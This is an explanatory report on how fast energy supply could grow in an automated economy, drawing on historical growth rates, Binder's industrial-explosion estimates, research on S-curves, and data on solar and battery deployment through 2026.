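# How fast energy supply could grow in an automated economy

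## What is being measured, and what "feasible" means

In an automated economy, AI systems and robots do all the physical and cognitive work of production. No country has such an economy today. A human workforce can grow only as fast as families raise children and schools train them, whereas a company can copy the software of an AI worker in minutes. Each running copy still needs chips and power, and many need a machine to act through. The growth of energy supply is therefore one of the main physical constraints on how fast an automated economy could expand.

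The direct power needs per worker look modest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US industrial statistics to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. The paper assumes that a humanoid robot draws about 1 kilowatt (kW) and a server with eight AI chips about 12 kW. It takes the computing power needed to match a human brain from a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith. At that estimate's central value, one server replaces more than a hundred workers, or roughly 0.1 kW per worker. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so this figure could be far too high or far too low. A billion robots would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the average output of all the world's power stations in 2025. The mines, smelters and factories that build the next machines would probably draw more than the robots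 and servers themselves.

The amount of energy needed per unit of output is not fixed. Over the past 75 years world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by the professional body for people who work in energy. Output per unit of energy rose by a little over 1% a year. Gains of that size matter a great deal when the economy grows at 3% a year, but hardly at all when it doubles every year or two. An automated economy might find savings much faster. But Binder's model implies that an economy growing as fast as it can would also shift towards machinery and metals, and those industries use a lot of energy.

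### Energy and electricity today

Joules and watt-hours are units of energy, while watts are units of power, the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts.

Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, before conversion losses. It includes coal, oil, gas, the heat from uranium, and sunlight turned into electricity. The Energy Institute puts the world's supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule, EJ, is a billion billion joules, or 278 terawatt-hours). That averages 19.0 TW, or about 2.3 kW per person. Oil, coal and gas made up 86% of it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a higher total for the same year, 655 EJ or about 20.8 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Much of the gap is probably because the Energy Institute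 counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out the firewood that households gather for themselves.

Power stations generated 32,202 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 by the Energy Institute's count, and 32,402 TWh by the IEA's, as given in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Both figures work out to an average output of about 3.7 terawatts. Users consumed less, 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), chiefly because power stations use some of their own output and grids lose some on the way. "Demand" does not reliably mean consumption, since the think tank Ember uses it for a figure much closer to generation, 31,779 TWh, as given in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

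Final energy is the energy that reaches homes, factories and vehicles as fuel, heat or electricity. Electricity made up 23% of it worldwide in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), which draws on the IEA's latest World Energy Outlook. Most of the rest is fuel that users burn.

Primary energy statistics count nuclear and solar power differently, which affects any comparison of growth rates. For a nuclear plant, the Energy Institute counts the reactor's heat, assuming that 33% of it becomes electricity. For solar panels, it counts only the electricity. In 2025, reactors generated 8.8% of the world's electricity and solar panels 8.7%, yet nuclear power counted as 31 EJ of primary energy and solar power as about 10 EJ. The Energy Institute adopted this method in 2025. It previously credited renewable sources with extra energy to make them comparable with fossil fuels, so figures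 from its older editions can't be compared directly with the new ones.

The convention makes primary energy an awkward measure for an economy moving to solar power. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) points out that roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is wasted during combustion. If solar panels replace a coal plant and deliver the same electricity, primary energy falls by about two-thirds of the coal's energy content. Growth in primary energy then understates growth in useful supply. Electricity is closer to what robots and servers need, and demand for it has grown twice as fast as overall energy demand since 2019, according to IEA figures reported by Hindustan Times.

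### Capacity and generation

The capacity of a plant is the most power it can deliver, in watts. Its generation is the energy it delivers over a period, in watt-hours. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by its capacity. A 1 GW plant that ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would have a capacity factor of 100% and generate 8.76 TWh.

No plant runs at full power all the time, and solar farms fall far short of it because of night and clouds. Suppose a solar farm has a capacity factor of 15% and a nuclear plant has one of 85%. These are round numbers, but not far from what typical plants achieve.

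| Plant with 1 GW of capacity | Assumed capacity factor | Generation in a year | Entry in primary energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 15% | 1.3 TWh | 1.3 TWh |
| Nuclear | 85% | 7.4 TWh | 22.6 TWh |

A gigawatt of nuclear capacity adds five to six times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar, and 17 times as much primary energy under the Energy Institute's convention. Solar also generates only in daylight, so a solar farm needs batteries or some other backup to run a factory through the night.

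Announcements of new solar plants nearly always give capacity, which makes the plants seem to supply more energy than they do. In 2025 the world added about 800 GW of renewable capacity, and roughly three-quarters of that, some 600 GW, was solar, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025* (2026). Solar generation rose by 600 TWh, or about 1 TWh for each new gigawatt. This ratio is only a rough guide, because panels installed in December generated almost nothing that year. Around eighty nuclear plants of the kind in the table would have matched the increase in generation.

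### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant proportional rate takes the same time for every doubling. If *g* is the continuous growth rate per year, an energy supply *E* becomes *E* × e^(*gt*) after *t* years. It doubles when e^(*gt*) equals 2, so the doubling time is 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Increase over one year | Increase over ten years |
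|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 2.0% | 1.2-fold |
| 10% a year | 6.9 years | 10.5% | 2.7-fold |
| 30% a year | 2.3 years | 35% | 20-fold |
| 100% a year | 8.3 months | 172% | 22,000-fold |

Official statistics usually give the increase from one year to the next instead of the continuous rate. The difference matters only when growth is fast. An industry whose output doubles each year has grown by 100% in the usual statistical sense, but its continuous rate is 69%. A continuous rate of 100% corresponds to a one-year increase of 172%. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of 1 + *r*, where *r* is the published increase.

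World energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025 and electricity generation by 3%, according to the Energy Institute. At those rates, primary energy would double in about 41 years and electricity in about 23. The average flow of primary energy increased by about 0.3 TW during the year. Doubling it in a single year would mean adding 19 TW, about sixty times as much.

### Three senses of "maximum feasible"

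Estimates of the fastest possible growth in energy supply can differ by orders of magnitude solely because people mean different things by "possible". The word may refer to what energy industries have achieved, what known production methods would allow if labour were free and owners reinvested all output, or what physics allows.

Past growth at a given rate shows that the rate is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that faster growth is impossible. Every historical rate comes from an economy in which labour cost money and suppliers had to find buyers, and in most cases no one was trying to expand supply as fast as engineering permitted. Rapid growth in one small source also does not show that the whole energy system could grow as fast. Solar generation rose by 30% in 2025, while total energy supply rose by 1.7%.

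The figure based on known production methods is different, and it has to come from a model because no economy has ever met the conditions. The model assumes that mines, factories and power plants keep today's designs, that labour is free or replaced by robots and computers, and that all output is reinvested in expansion. The fastest rate at which every industry can then grow together is the maximum balanced growth rate, which Binder estimates for the US at about one doubling a year. This rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for expansion. Today's economy, with its restaurants, offices and consumer goods, would take several years to shift to that mix in his calculations.

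Binder calls the same rate both a maximum and a conservative lower bound. The estimate holds technology fixed, so the rate is the fastest that today's methods could sustain. Better methods would raise that limit, so the rate is also a lower bound on what improved technology would make possible. Actual growth could still be far slower.

Physics allows growth many times faster than any industry has achieved. Some bacteria copy themselves, including the machinery that captures their energy, in less than an hour. Thermodynamics does limit the speed of physical growth, as Binder discusses in an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. For planning, physical limits matter more for the duration of fast growth than for its speed. Growth at a continuous rate of 100% a year is conceivable for a few years but could not last a decade on Earth, because today's 19 TW would exceed all the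 sunlight that the Earth intercepts, about 174,000 TW, in a little over nine years.

Each of these limits is an upper bound on growth that holds only under certain assumptions. Where several bounds apply at once, growth cannot exceed the lowest. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows, for instance, that each industry's payback time caps the growth of the whole economy, and the time a solar panel takes to return the energy used to make it similarly caps the growth of a solar-powered energy system. These bounds are not forecasts, because the calculations don't consider whether anyone will try to grow that fast.

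An economy can grow far more slowly than its physical limit allows if it reinvests little of its output. Suppose the maximum rate with full reinvestment is 80% a year, close to Binder's estimate for factories that run far more hours than usual. Suppose also that growth is proportional to the share of net output (what remains after replacing worn-out equipment) that goes into expansion. An economy that reinvests half of its net output then grows at 40% a year and doubles in about 21 months, while one that reinvests 4% grows at roughly 3%, much like the world economy now.

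People disagree about whether owners would reinvest so much. One commenter on Binder's post objected that production exists because somebody wants the product, so as long as people stay in control, an economy can grow only as fast as their wants do. Another replied that governments or firms could put unlimited output into an arms race or into remaking the world to suit an ideology. The reply shows that rapid growth doesn't require ordinary consumption to grow as fast, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone would choose such a course or that others would let them.

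An economist could accept full automation and still expect slow growth, because voters, regulators or owners would hold expansion back. Binder's arithmetic therefore doesn't support his argument that the usual economic prediction, a few extra percentage points of growth from AI, amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen. The title of his essay for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), has the same problem. He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI able to do the cognitive work that people do. His input-output calculation supports the subtitle's claim that a fully automated economy "could double its output roughly every year", but the title's claim that an explosion will happen needs a separate argument about what people and governments would choose.

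## The fastest growth of energy supply on record

The world's total energy supply has never doubled in much less than 14 years. Some national electricity systems have doubled in five to nine years, and a new fuel or technology can double its output every two or three years while it is small. A yearly doubling would be about twice as fast as the quickest of these and 14 times as fast as the slowest, so a forecaster's choice of comparison matters a great deal.

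### The world, countries and single fuels

Long energy series often join estimates from several compilers. Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026), for example, uses the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's world totals before 1965 and the Energy Institute's after that. A change of method at the join can look like growth, so each row in the table uses a single dataset. Figures for periods that start or end in 1880, 1900, 1940 or 1950 come from the ten-year series in Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*. Figures for 1960 to 1973 come from US Interior Department data in the National Academies' *U.S. Energy Policy in the Global Economic Context*, and the latest world figure comes from the Energy Institute. The rows for China, South Korea and US shale gas use rounded official totals.

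Growth is the average yearly increase. Starting size is average power over the year. For fuels, it is the heat they contain.

| Energy supply | Period | Starting size | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, primary energy with firewood | 1950–1970 | 2.9 TW | 4.5% | 16 years |
| World, primary energy without firewood | 1960–1973 | 4.4 TW | 5.1% | 14 years |
| World, primary energy without firewood | 2024–2025 | 18.7 TW | 1.7% | 41 years |
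| World, electricity | 1960–1973 | 270 GW | 7.4% | 9.7 years |
| North America, primary energy | 1940–1950 | 800 GW | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Russia and eastern Europe, primary energy | 1950–1960 | 350 GW | 7.5% | 9.6 years |
| Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, primary energy | 1960–1973 | 300 GW | 8.3% | 8.7 years |
| Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, electricity | 1960–1973 | 29 GW | 9.3% | 7.8 years |
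| China, electricity | 2000–2024 | 155 GW | 8.7% | 8.3 years |
| South Korea, electricity | 1961–2000 | 0.2 GW | about 13% | about 5.5 years |
| Oil, world | 1880–1900 | 4 GW | about 11% | about 6.5 years |
| Oil, world | 1950–1970 | 670 GW | 7.7% | 9.3 years |
| Natural gas, western Europe | 1960–1973 | 13 GW | 22.5% | 3.4 years |
| Nuclear electricity, world | 1960–1973 | 0.3 GW | about 40% | about 2 years |
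| Shale gas, United States | 2007–2012 | 45 GW | about 50% | 1.7 years |

World energy supply grew fastest in the post-war decades. It grew 4.5% a year between 1950 and 1970, or 5.3% excluding firewood, whose use grew slowly. Growth then fell to 2.4% a year between 1972 and 1990 and to 1.4% between 1990 and 2004, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The world added about 0.25 TW of average supply a year in the 1960s and about 0.3 TW in 2025, but the 2025 increase is a smaller percentage because total supply is now more than three times as large.

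Countries have expanded their energy supply fastest while industrialising. China's power stations generated about 1,360 TWh in 2000 and about 10,100 TWh in 2024. Growth averaged 12% a year in the first ten years and 6% after that. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts the rise in Chinese electricity demand at 7% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. A 5% increase in a system that size is about 500 TWh, more than a third of what China generated in 2000. South Korea sustained faster growth for four decades, but started from an average output of only 0.2 GW. Japan alone probably grew faster than the table shows, because the dataset combines it with three countries that had industrialised earlier.

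Electricity supply usually grows faster than total energy supply, because electricity also replaces fuel that people used to burn directly. A country's electricity figures therefore tend to overstate how fast its total energy supply grew.

The Second World War put the United States under pressure to expand its energy supply. North American energy consumption rose by 3.7% a year in the 1940s, not far above the long-run US rate of 2.9% a year since 1650 given by the physicist Tom Murphy in *Can Economic Growth Last?* on Do the Math. But the figure for the 1940s also includes the years after the war. US electricity generation rose by about half from 1940 to 1945, or some 8% a year, partly because existing plants ran for more hours. In the peacetime boom from 1960 to 1973, it grew by 6.6% a year.

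Individual energy sources have grown several times faster from a small base. Nuclear power went from 0.1% of world electricity in 1960 to 3.1% in 1973. Its output therefore grew by between 35% and 47% a year, a wide range because the 0.1% is rounded. Natural gas went from 1.5% of western Europe's energy to almost 11% in the same period, and US shale gas output rose eightfold in five years. All of these industries drew workers, steel and money from economies far larger than themselves, which an economy trying to expand its whole energy supply at such a rate could not do.

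### Why a source slows as it grows

No energy source can grow faster than total supply forever. If a source grows at a continuous rate *g* while total energy supply grows at *G*, its share of the total grows at *g* − *G*. A source that supplies 1% of the world's energy and grows at 23% a year, while the total grows at 2%, would supply all of it after 22 years, so its growth has to slow before then. The dispute is about how early the slowdown begins.

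*No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, a 2009 *Nature* article by Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell, puts the end of exponential growth very early. It proposes two "laws" of energy deployment, which slides from the National Academies restate. First, a new technology grows exponentially for a few decades. In the twentieth century, new technologies typically grew tenfold per decade, or 26% a year. Second, once the technology becomes "material", at around 1% of world energy (now about 0.19 TW), growth turns roughly linear, with industry adding about the same amount each year until the technology settles at a market share. According to the slides, growth changes because companies avoid building more factories than they will need and owners are reluctant to retire old plants.

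Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020), a blog post that draws on a discussion with Haigh, uses a simple model to explain the problem with factories. In the model, solar panels that last 35 years must eventually meet all of the world's energy demand, which starts at about 600 EJ a year and grows by 1% a year. In one scenario, solar keeps growing exponentially and meets all demand by 2040. By then factories could make 18,000 GW of panels a year, twice as much as three years earlier, but they would lose most of their orders almost at once. Investors who expected this would stop building factories long before 2040. In the other scenario, manufacturing levels off at around 3,000 GW a year. The factories stay busy, but solar takes 30 years longer to meet all demand.

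The scenarios differ by a factor of six because a solar industry that doubles every three years ends its expansion adding six times as many panels a year as the world will need afterwards. Let *S* be the stock of panels that meets all demand, *d* the growth rate of demand and *L* the life of a panel. Once solar meets all demand, the world needs *S* × (*d* + 1/*L*) of new panels a year to cover growth and replacement. With *d* at 1% and *L* at 35 years, that is 3.9% of *S*. Doubling every three years is a continuous growth rate of 23%, so the industry is adding about 23% of *S* a year when its expansion ends.

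The surplus depends heavily on *d*. If energy demand doubled every year, *d* would be 69%, and a panel industry growing at the same rate would never have idle factories. The mechanism Kramer and Haigh describe explains why a source would slow while taking over a market that barely grows, but not why total energy supply would slow in an economy whose demand keeps pace.

Nor does the history of the fossil fuels fit their pattern well. Glen Peters, a climate and energy researcher whose criticism prompted the Shell post, argued on Twitter that the older sources, nuclear excepted, kept growing exponentially, only more slowly because they had to crowd out others. The figures in Encyclopédie de l'énergie support him:

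- Oil passed 1% of world energy in about 1890. It then grew by 7% a year for eighty years, until it supplied 43%. Under linear growth its yearly additions would have stayed the same, but in the 1960s they were eighty times as large as in the 1890s.
- Natural gas had passed 1% by 1920 and grew by 7.8% a year for the next fifty years.
- Coal already supplied more than 2% in 1800. It grew by about 4% a year until the First World War, when it supplied over half.

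Oil doesn't seem to have had a phase of 26% annual growth either, at least not after 1880. The two laws hold only in a weaker form, which is that no source has kept growing 20% or 30% a year once it was a large part of world supply.

Wind and solar power have both passed Kramer and Haigh's threshold. By the Energy Institute's accounting, each supplies between 1.6% and 1.7% of the world's primary energy. In 2025 wind generation grew by 8% and solar generation by 30%. According to Carbon Brief, their combined generation grew fivefold in a decade, or about 17% a year. In 2025 it grew by 18%. Wind has slowed much as Kramer and Haigh would have expected, but solar hasn't, even though their shares are almost the same. Share alone therefore can't determine when growth turns linear.

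People who simply extended the exponential curve have done worse. The Shell post cites a 2016 forecast by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who observed that solar had a 2% market share, doubling every two years, and concluded that it could reach 100% in twelve years. At that rate, its share would have been about 45% in 2025. Solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity that year, and a much smaller share of its energy. Kurzweil was arguing against a straight-line forecast of half a percentage point a year, which gives 6.5% for 2025.

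### How fast countries have added wind and solar power

Researchers who study the spread of technologies often use an S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The usual version is the logistic function, *f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the final level, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where the yearly addition is *kL*/4. If a technology begins by growing at 30% a year and ends up supplying 20% of a country's electricity, its largest yearly addition is 1.5% of the country's electricity supply.

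*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted such curves to wind and solar generation country by country. It covered the 60 largest electricity systems, which account for 95% of the world's electricity, according to the same researchers' *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* for the Breakthrough Institute. Most of the countries where growth had become steady were already past the steepest point. At that point, onshore wind had typically added 0.8% of total electricity supply a year (0.6–1.1% in the middle half of countries) and solar 0.6% (0.4–0.9%). The fastest growth was in small countries, with Ireland reaching 2.6% for wind and Chile 1.8% for solar. Among large countries, the UK reached 1.5% for wind and Japan 1.1% for solar.

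Each percentage is a source's yearly addition divided by all the electricity that a country uses. It therefore measures how much the source contributes to the growth of the whole system, and is not comparable with the source's own growth rate. If wind and solar both grew at their typical peak rates and every other source stayed constant, a country's electricity supply would grow by 1.4% a year.

Cherp and colleagues asked whether climate scenarios are realistic. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, solar has to add more than 1.4% of world electricity supply a year, and in a quarter of them more than 3.3%. They doubt that the whole world could match the fastest countries, because countries that adopted wind and solar later had not reached higher peak growth rates. They suggest that less favourable economic and political conditions cancelled out the benefit of cheaper technology.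 Their case is weaker for wind, because half of the scenarios require more than 1.3% a year, a rate the UK had already exceeded.

The peaks greatly understate how fast a country can add electricity. China's whole electricity system grew by 12% a year in the 2000s. Wind and solar took off first in the EU and other rich countries, where electricity demand was barely growing and most new wind farms had to displace existing plants. The peaks therefore show how fast these countries replaced one source with another under the policies of the time.

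World solar generation grew by 600 TWh in 2025, or 1.9% of that year's electricity. That is three times the typical national peak that Cherp and colleagues measured and slightly more than Chile's record. One exceptional year is weaker evidence than a fitted curve, but growing this fast is much harder for the entire world than for Chile.

The same research group has also changed its mind about S-curves. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, including Cherp and Vinichenko, found that growth often comes in pulses. In China, Australia, Greece and the Netherlands, for example, wind or solar growth peaked, slowed and then became faster than before. Changes in subsidies, market rules or state investment can set off a new pulse. An S-curve fitted after the first pulse will then show a false ceiling, while a curve based only on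 the early years tends to overshoot. The researchers could not find a global peak in solar growth.

Their replacement is a statistical model trained on 13,000 simulated worlds to relate growth in early-adopting countries to growth worldwide. Each world has 150 countries, where adoption takes off at different times. When they gave the model data up to 2015, it projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, and the actual share was 7%. It did better in such tests than plain logistic or exponential curves. Its central projection for solar in 2030 is 12.3% of world electricity, with a middle range of 10.6% to 14.8%. That already looks low, because solar would reach about 15.5% in 2030 if it only repeated its 2025 increase every year and total generation grew by 3% a year.

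### Whether the record understates what is possible

There is good evidence that demand, more than the ability to build, determined the speed of most past growth. Between 1960 and 1973, world energy use and world output grew at almost the same rate, according to the National Academies. Then the price of oil quadrupled. World energy use did not grow in 1974–75 or in 1980–83, according to the overview *World energy use since 1970*, but it grew by 2.8% a year between 1983 and 1989, after prices had fallen and economies had recovered. In the US, energy use grew by 3.2% a year before 1973, in an almost perfect exponential curve, but by only 0.9% a year from 1973 to 2002, according to figures from Syracuse University. Prices and recessions explain these changes much better than any change in how fast engineers could build power stations.

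Other restraints on past growth, such as scarce labour and low reinvestment, would also be weaker in an automated economy. Long plant lifetimes would matter less too, because plants that last forty years leave little need for new ones only when demand is flat. Energy supply could therefore grow much faster than it has in the past.

But some governments did want all the energy they could get, and their energy supply didn't grow unusually fast. Soviet-style planning put heavy industry first, yet energy use in Russia and eastern Europe grew by 7.5% a year in the 1950s. From 1960 to 1973 electricity production in the communist countries grew by 8.6% a year, a little slower than in the group of market economies that includes Japan. The US war effort raised electricity generation by some 8% a year. Asian coal use grew by 16% a year in the 1950s, but from a post-war low, and Chinese statistics from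 the end of that decade are notoriously unreliable. If weak demand had been the only thing holding back ordinary economies, energy supply in planned and wartime economies should have grown several times faster than it did.

But none of these governments had free labour either. Wartime America was short of workers, and it sent steel and aluminium to shipyards and aircraft factories before power stations. Planned economies had to feed, house and train their workers, and they maintained large armies. These cases remove only one restraint, so they can't show how fast an economy would grow without any.

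China allows a rough check on the size of the effect. Binder's estimates imply that an economy would grow by 69% to 80% a year with full reinvestment. China has invested around 40% of its GDP, before depreciation, for much of this century. If a quarter of its net output went into expansion, and growth is proportional to the share reinvested, China should have grown by 17% to 20% a year. Its electricity supply grew by 12% a year in its fastest decade. A shortfall of about this size is to be expected, because much of the investment went into housing and roads, which don't produce machines, and labour was not free. The comparison is too crude to confirm Binder's model, but it suggests that the model isn't wildly out of line with experience.

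The historical rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast energy supply could eventually grow in an automated economy, but a better guide to its first years, when it would still depend on the factories, supply chains and permit offices it inherited. Doubling total energy supply every year would be at least five times as fast as the growth any national electricity system in the table has sustained, so any argument that it is possible has to rely on models of production.

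## Solar panels and batteries: doubling times and what slows them

Solar power supplies nearly a tenth of the world's electricity, and its generation has doubled about every three years for the past decade. Energy sources usually grow that fast only when they are tiny. In 2026, though, the world is likely to install fewer panels than in 2025, mainly because solar power sells for less and less at midday and China has stopped protecting new solar farms from those prices. Panels are not in short supply, since factories could make far more than anyone is buying.

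### Growth since 2010

Estimates of the solar capacity added in 2025 range from 605 GW, the IEA figure given in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), to 664 GW, in *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026) from SolarPower Europe, the European industry's trade association. Such gaps arise partly because some figures count the direct-current (DC) power that panels produce in full sun, while some governments report the smaller alternating-current (AC) power that a solar farm can send to the grid.

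The table uses SolarPower Europe's DC figures for capacity from 2022 on. Generation figures from 2015 on come from Ember, and the latest are in *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). The earlier entries are rounded industry totals. The last row combines several forecasts.

| Year | Added in the year | Total at year end | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 GW | 40 GW | 32 TWh |
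| 2015 | 50 GW | 230 GW | 256 TWh |
| 2020 | 140 GW | 770 GW | 853 TWh |
| 2022 | 244 GW | 1,200 GW | 1,333 TWh |
| 2023 | 452 GW | 1,600 GW | 1,664 TWh |
| 2024 | 595 GW | 2,200 GW | 2,143 TWh |
| 2025 | 664 GW | 2,900 GW | 2,778 TWh |
| 2026 (forecast) | 556–650 GW | about 3,500 GW | about 3,400 TWh |

These figures give the following doubling times.

| Period | Yearly additions | Total capacity | Generation |
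|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 2015–2020 | 3.4 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 2020–2025 | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 2024–2025 | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 2025–2026 (forecast) | falling | 3.4–4 years | about 3.5 years |

A change in the pace of solar growth appears first in yearly additions, then in total capacity, and last in generation. The growth rate of total capacity is the year's additions divided by the capacity already installed. It was 38% in 2023 and will be around 20% in 2026. Generation lags capacity because many new panels start operating late in the year.

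Because of this lag, solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, its fastest rate in eight years, even though additions grew by only 12%. An Ember analyst told PV Tech that the growth in generation meant the exponential curve was still intact. That was true of generation, but the 2025 growth came mostly from panels installed in 2024 and early 2025. The IEA expects solar to generate around 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA: Renewables To Overtake Coal As Top Power Source In 2026*. That would be growth of about 22%.

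### The fall in 2026

Most forecasters expect solar additions to fall in 2026, which by SolarPower Europe's count would be the first fall since its records began in 2000. In early 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 753 GW of new solar for 2026. It lowered the figure to 649 GW that December and to 584 GW ten months later, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November 2026 its forecast was down to 556 GW, 15% below its count of 655 GW for 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). SolarPower Europe's June forecast was 612 GW. The consultancy Intertek CEA still expects roughly 650 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026* (2026).

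China accounts for all of the decline in global solar additions. In BloombergNEF's figures, Chinese additions fall from 383 GW to 243 GW, while additions in the rest of the world rise from 272 GW to 313 GW. Official Chinese data, which use AC ratings, show 111 GW added in the first nine months of 2026, down from 240 GW in the same months of 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026).

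Until the end of May 2025, new solar farms in China received a fixed price for their electricity. Farms connected after that date have to compete in auctions and sell at market prices. Developers hurried to finish before the deadline, and official figures show that about 93 GW was connected in May alone, after which additions fell sharply. Joule Post reports that large state-owned developers typically want a return of 6.5% and other developers 8%, and that they are postponing projects that no longer meet these targets.

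Some of the fall is therefore a matter of timing, because developers rushed to finish farms in spring 2025 that would otherwise have opened later. Timing can't explain all of it, though. BloombergNEF has also cut its 2030 forecast by more than 200 GW from its most optimistic version, and it attributes the slowdown to saturation in the largest markets. SolarPower Europe calls the fall temporary and expects 864 GW of additions in 2030, but even that path would double total capacity only every 4.2 years. The IEA is more cautious, expecting about 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026). That is 600 GW a year, which by the IEA's own count means no growth in annual additions.

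For nearly two decades, most analysts predicted far too little solar, which is a reason to doubt that additions will stay flat. But BloombergNEF's forecast of 753 GW now looks about 35% too high, so forecasts are no longer always too low.

Growth is still fast where power is scarce or expensive. Additions in 2025 rose by 49% in India and tripled in Saudi Arabia. In Pakistan, households and small firms tired of outages and high bills bought panels largely without waiting for the grid. Solar's share of the country's electricity rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025, and solar generation grew by 85% in 2025 alone. Growth there has since slowed, and GlobalData's analysts name Pakistan, China and the United States among the causes of the 2026 fall in global installations, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026).

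### Batteries

Grid batteries have grown faster than solar, from a much smaller base. A battery's power, in gigawatts, is how fast it can deliver energy, and its capacity, in gigawatt-hours (GWh), is how much it can hold. The figures for 2020 and for cell production are rounded industry totals.

| Yearly amount | Period | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid batteries added | 2020–2025 | 10 GWh | 250 GWh | 1.1 years |
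| Grid batteries added | 2024–2025 | 171 GWh | 250 GWh | 1.8 years |
| Grid batteries added (forecast) | 2026–2027 | 535 GWh | 638 GWh | 3.9 years |
| Lithium-ion cells produced | 2010–2020 | 20 GWh | 200 GWh | 3.0 years |
| Lithium-ion cells produced | 2020–2024 | 200 GWh | 1,000 GWh | 1.7 years |

The forecasts are BloombergNEF's, as reported in pv magazine Deutschland's *BNEF prognostiziert 209 Gigawatt neue Batteriespeicher-Leistung weltweit 2027* (2026). BloombergNEF and Ember may not count the same installations, so the jump from 250 GWh to 535 GWh probably overstates growth in 2026. BloombergNEF itself estimates 45% growth that year, apparently in power rather than energy.

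Most battery cells go into cars, so grid storage can grow very quickly for a while by taking a larger share of the cells that factories already make. It can also use spare factory capacity, since the IEA estimates that factories could have made about 3,000 GWh of cells in 2024, three times what they sold.

Fulghum and colleagues put the price of battery packs for stationary storage at $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down 45% from a year earlier, after a 20% drop in 2024. Based on recent auctions and interviews with developers, Ember estimates that solar power with enough storage to deliver on demand costs about $76 per megawatt-hour. It considers this cheaper than power from a new gas plant, particularly in countries that import liquefied gas.

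### From polysilicon to solar farm

Solar panels start as quartz. Smelters turn it into silicon metal, and chemical plants purify the metal into polysilicon. Other factories melt the polysilicon, grow it into ingots and saw the ingots into thin wafers. Cell makers add electrically active layers and metal contacts to each wafer, and module makers wire the cells together and seal them behind glass. Builders then mount the modules and connect them to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current.

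The table gives rounded industry estimates for China, which makes most of the world's panels, and for world capacity around the end of 2024. Build times exclude permits and the months a new factory needs to reach full output.

| Step | Time to build | Yearly world capacity | Compared with 2025 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 18–24 months | 3 million tonnes, enough for about 1,400 GW | 2.1 times |
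| Ingots and wafers | 9–15 months | over 1,100 GW | 1.7 times |
| Cells | 9–12 months | over 1,100 GW | 1.7 times |
| Modules | 6–9 months | over 1,100 GW | 1.7 times |
| Large solar farm | 6–18 months | 664 GW installed | – |

Polysilicon plants take the longest to build of any factories in the solar supply chain, and a shortage of them slowed the whole chain in 2021 and 2022. A kilogram of polysilicon cost about $7 in mid-2020 and nearly $40 two years later, because demand had risen faster than companies could finish new plants. By 2024 the plants were running and the price was back below $10. A construction lag of under two years had caused a severe shortage in an industry that was doubling every two or three years, and the same lag would cause a worse one in an industry that doubled every year.

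Since then the problem has been oversupply. Module manufacturing capacity at least doubled between 2021 and 2023, and most of the largest Chinese makers lost money in 2024 and 2025. Joule Post found that panels in Europe sold for an average of €0.114 per watt in September 2026, with some distributors asking about €0.08 to clear stock from cancelled and delayed projects.

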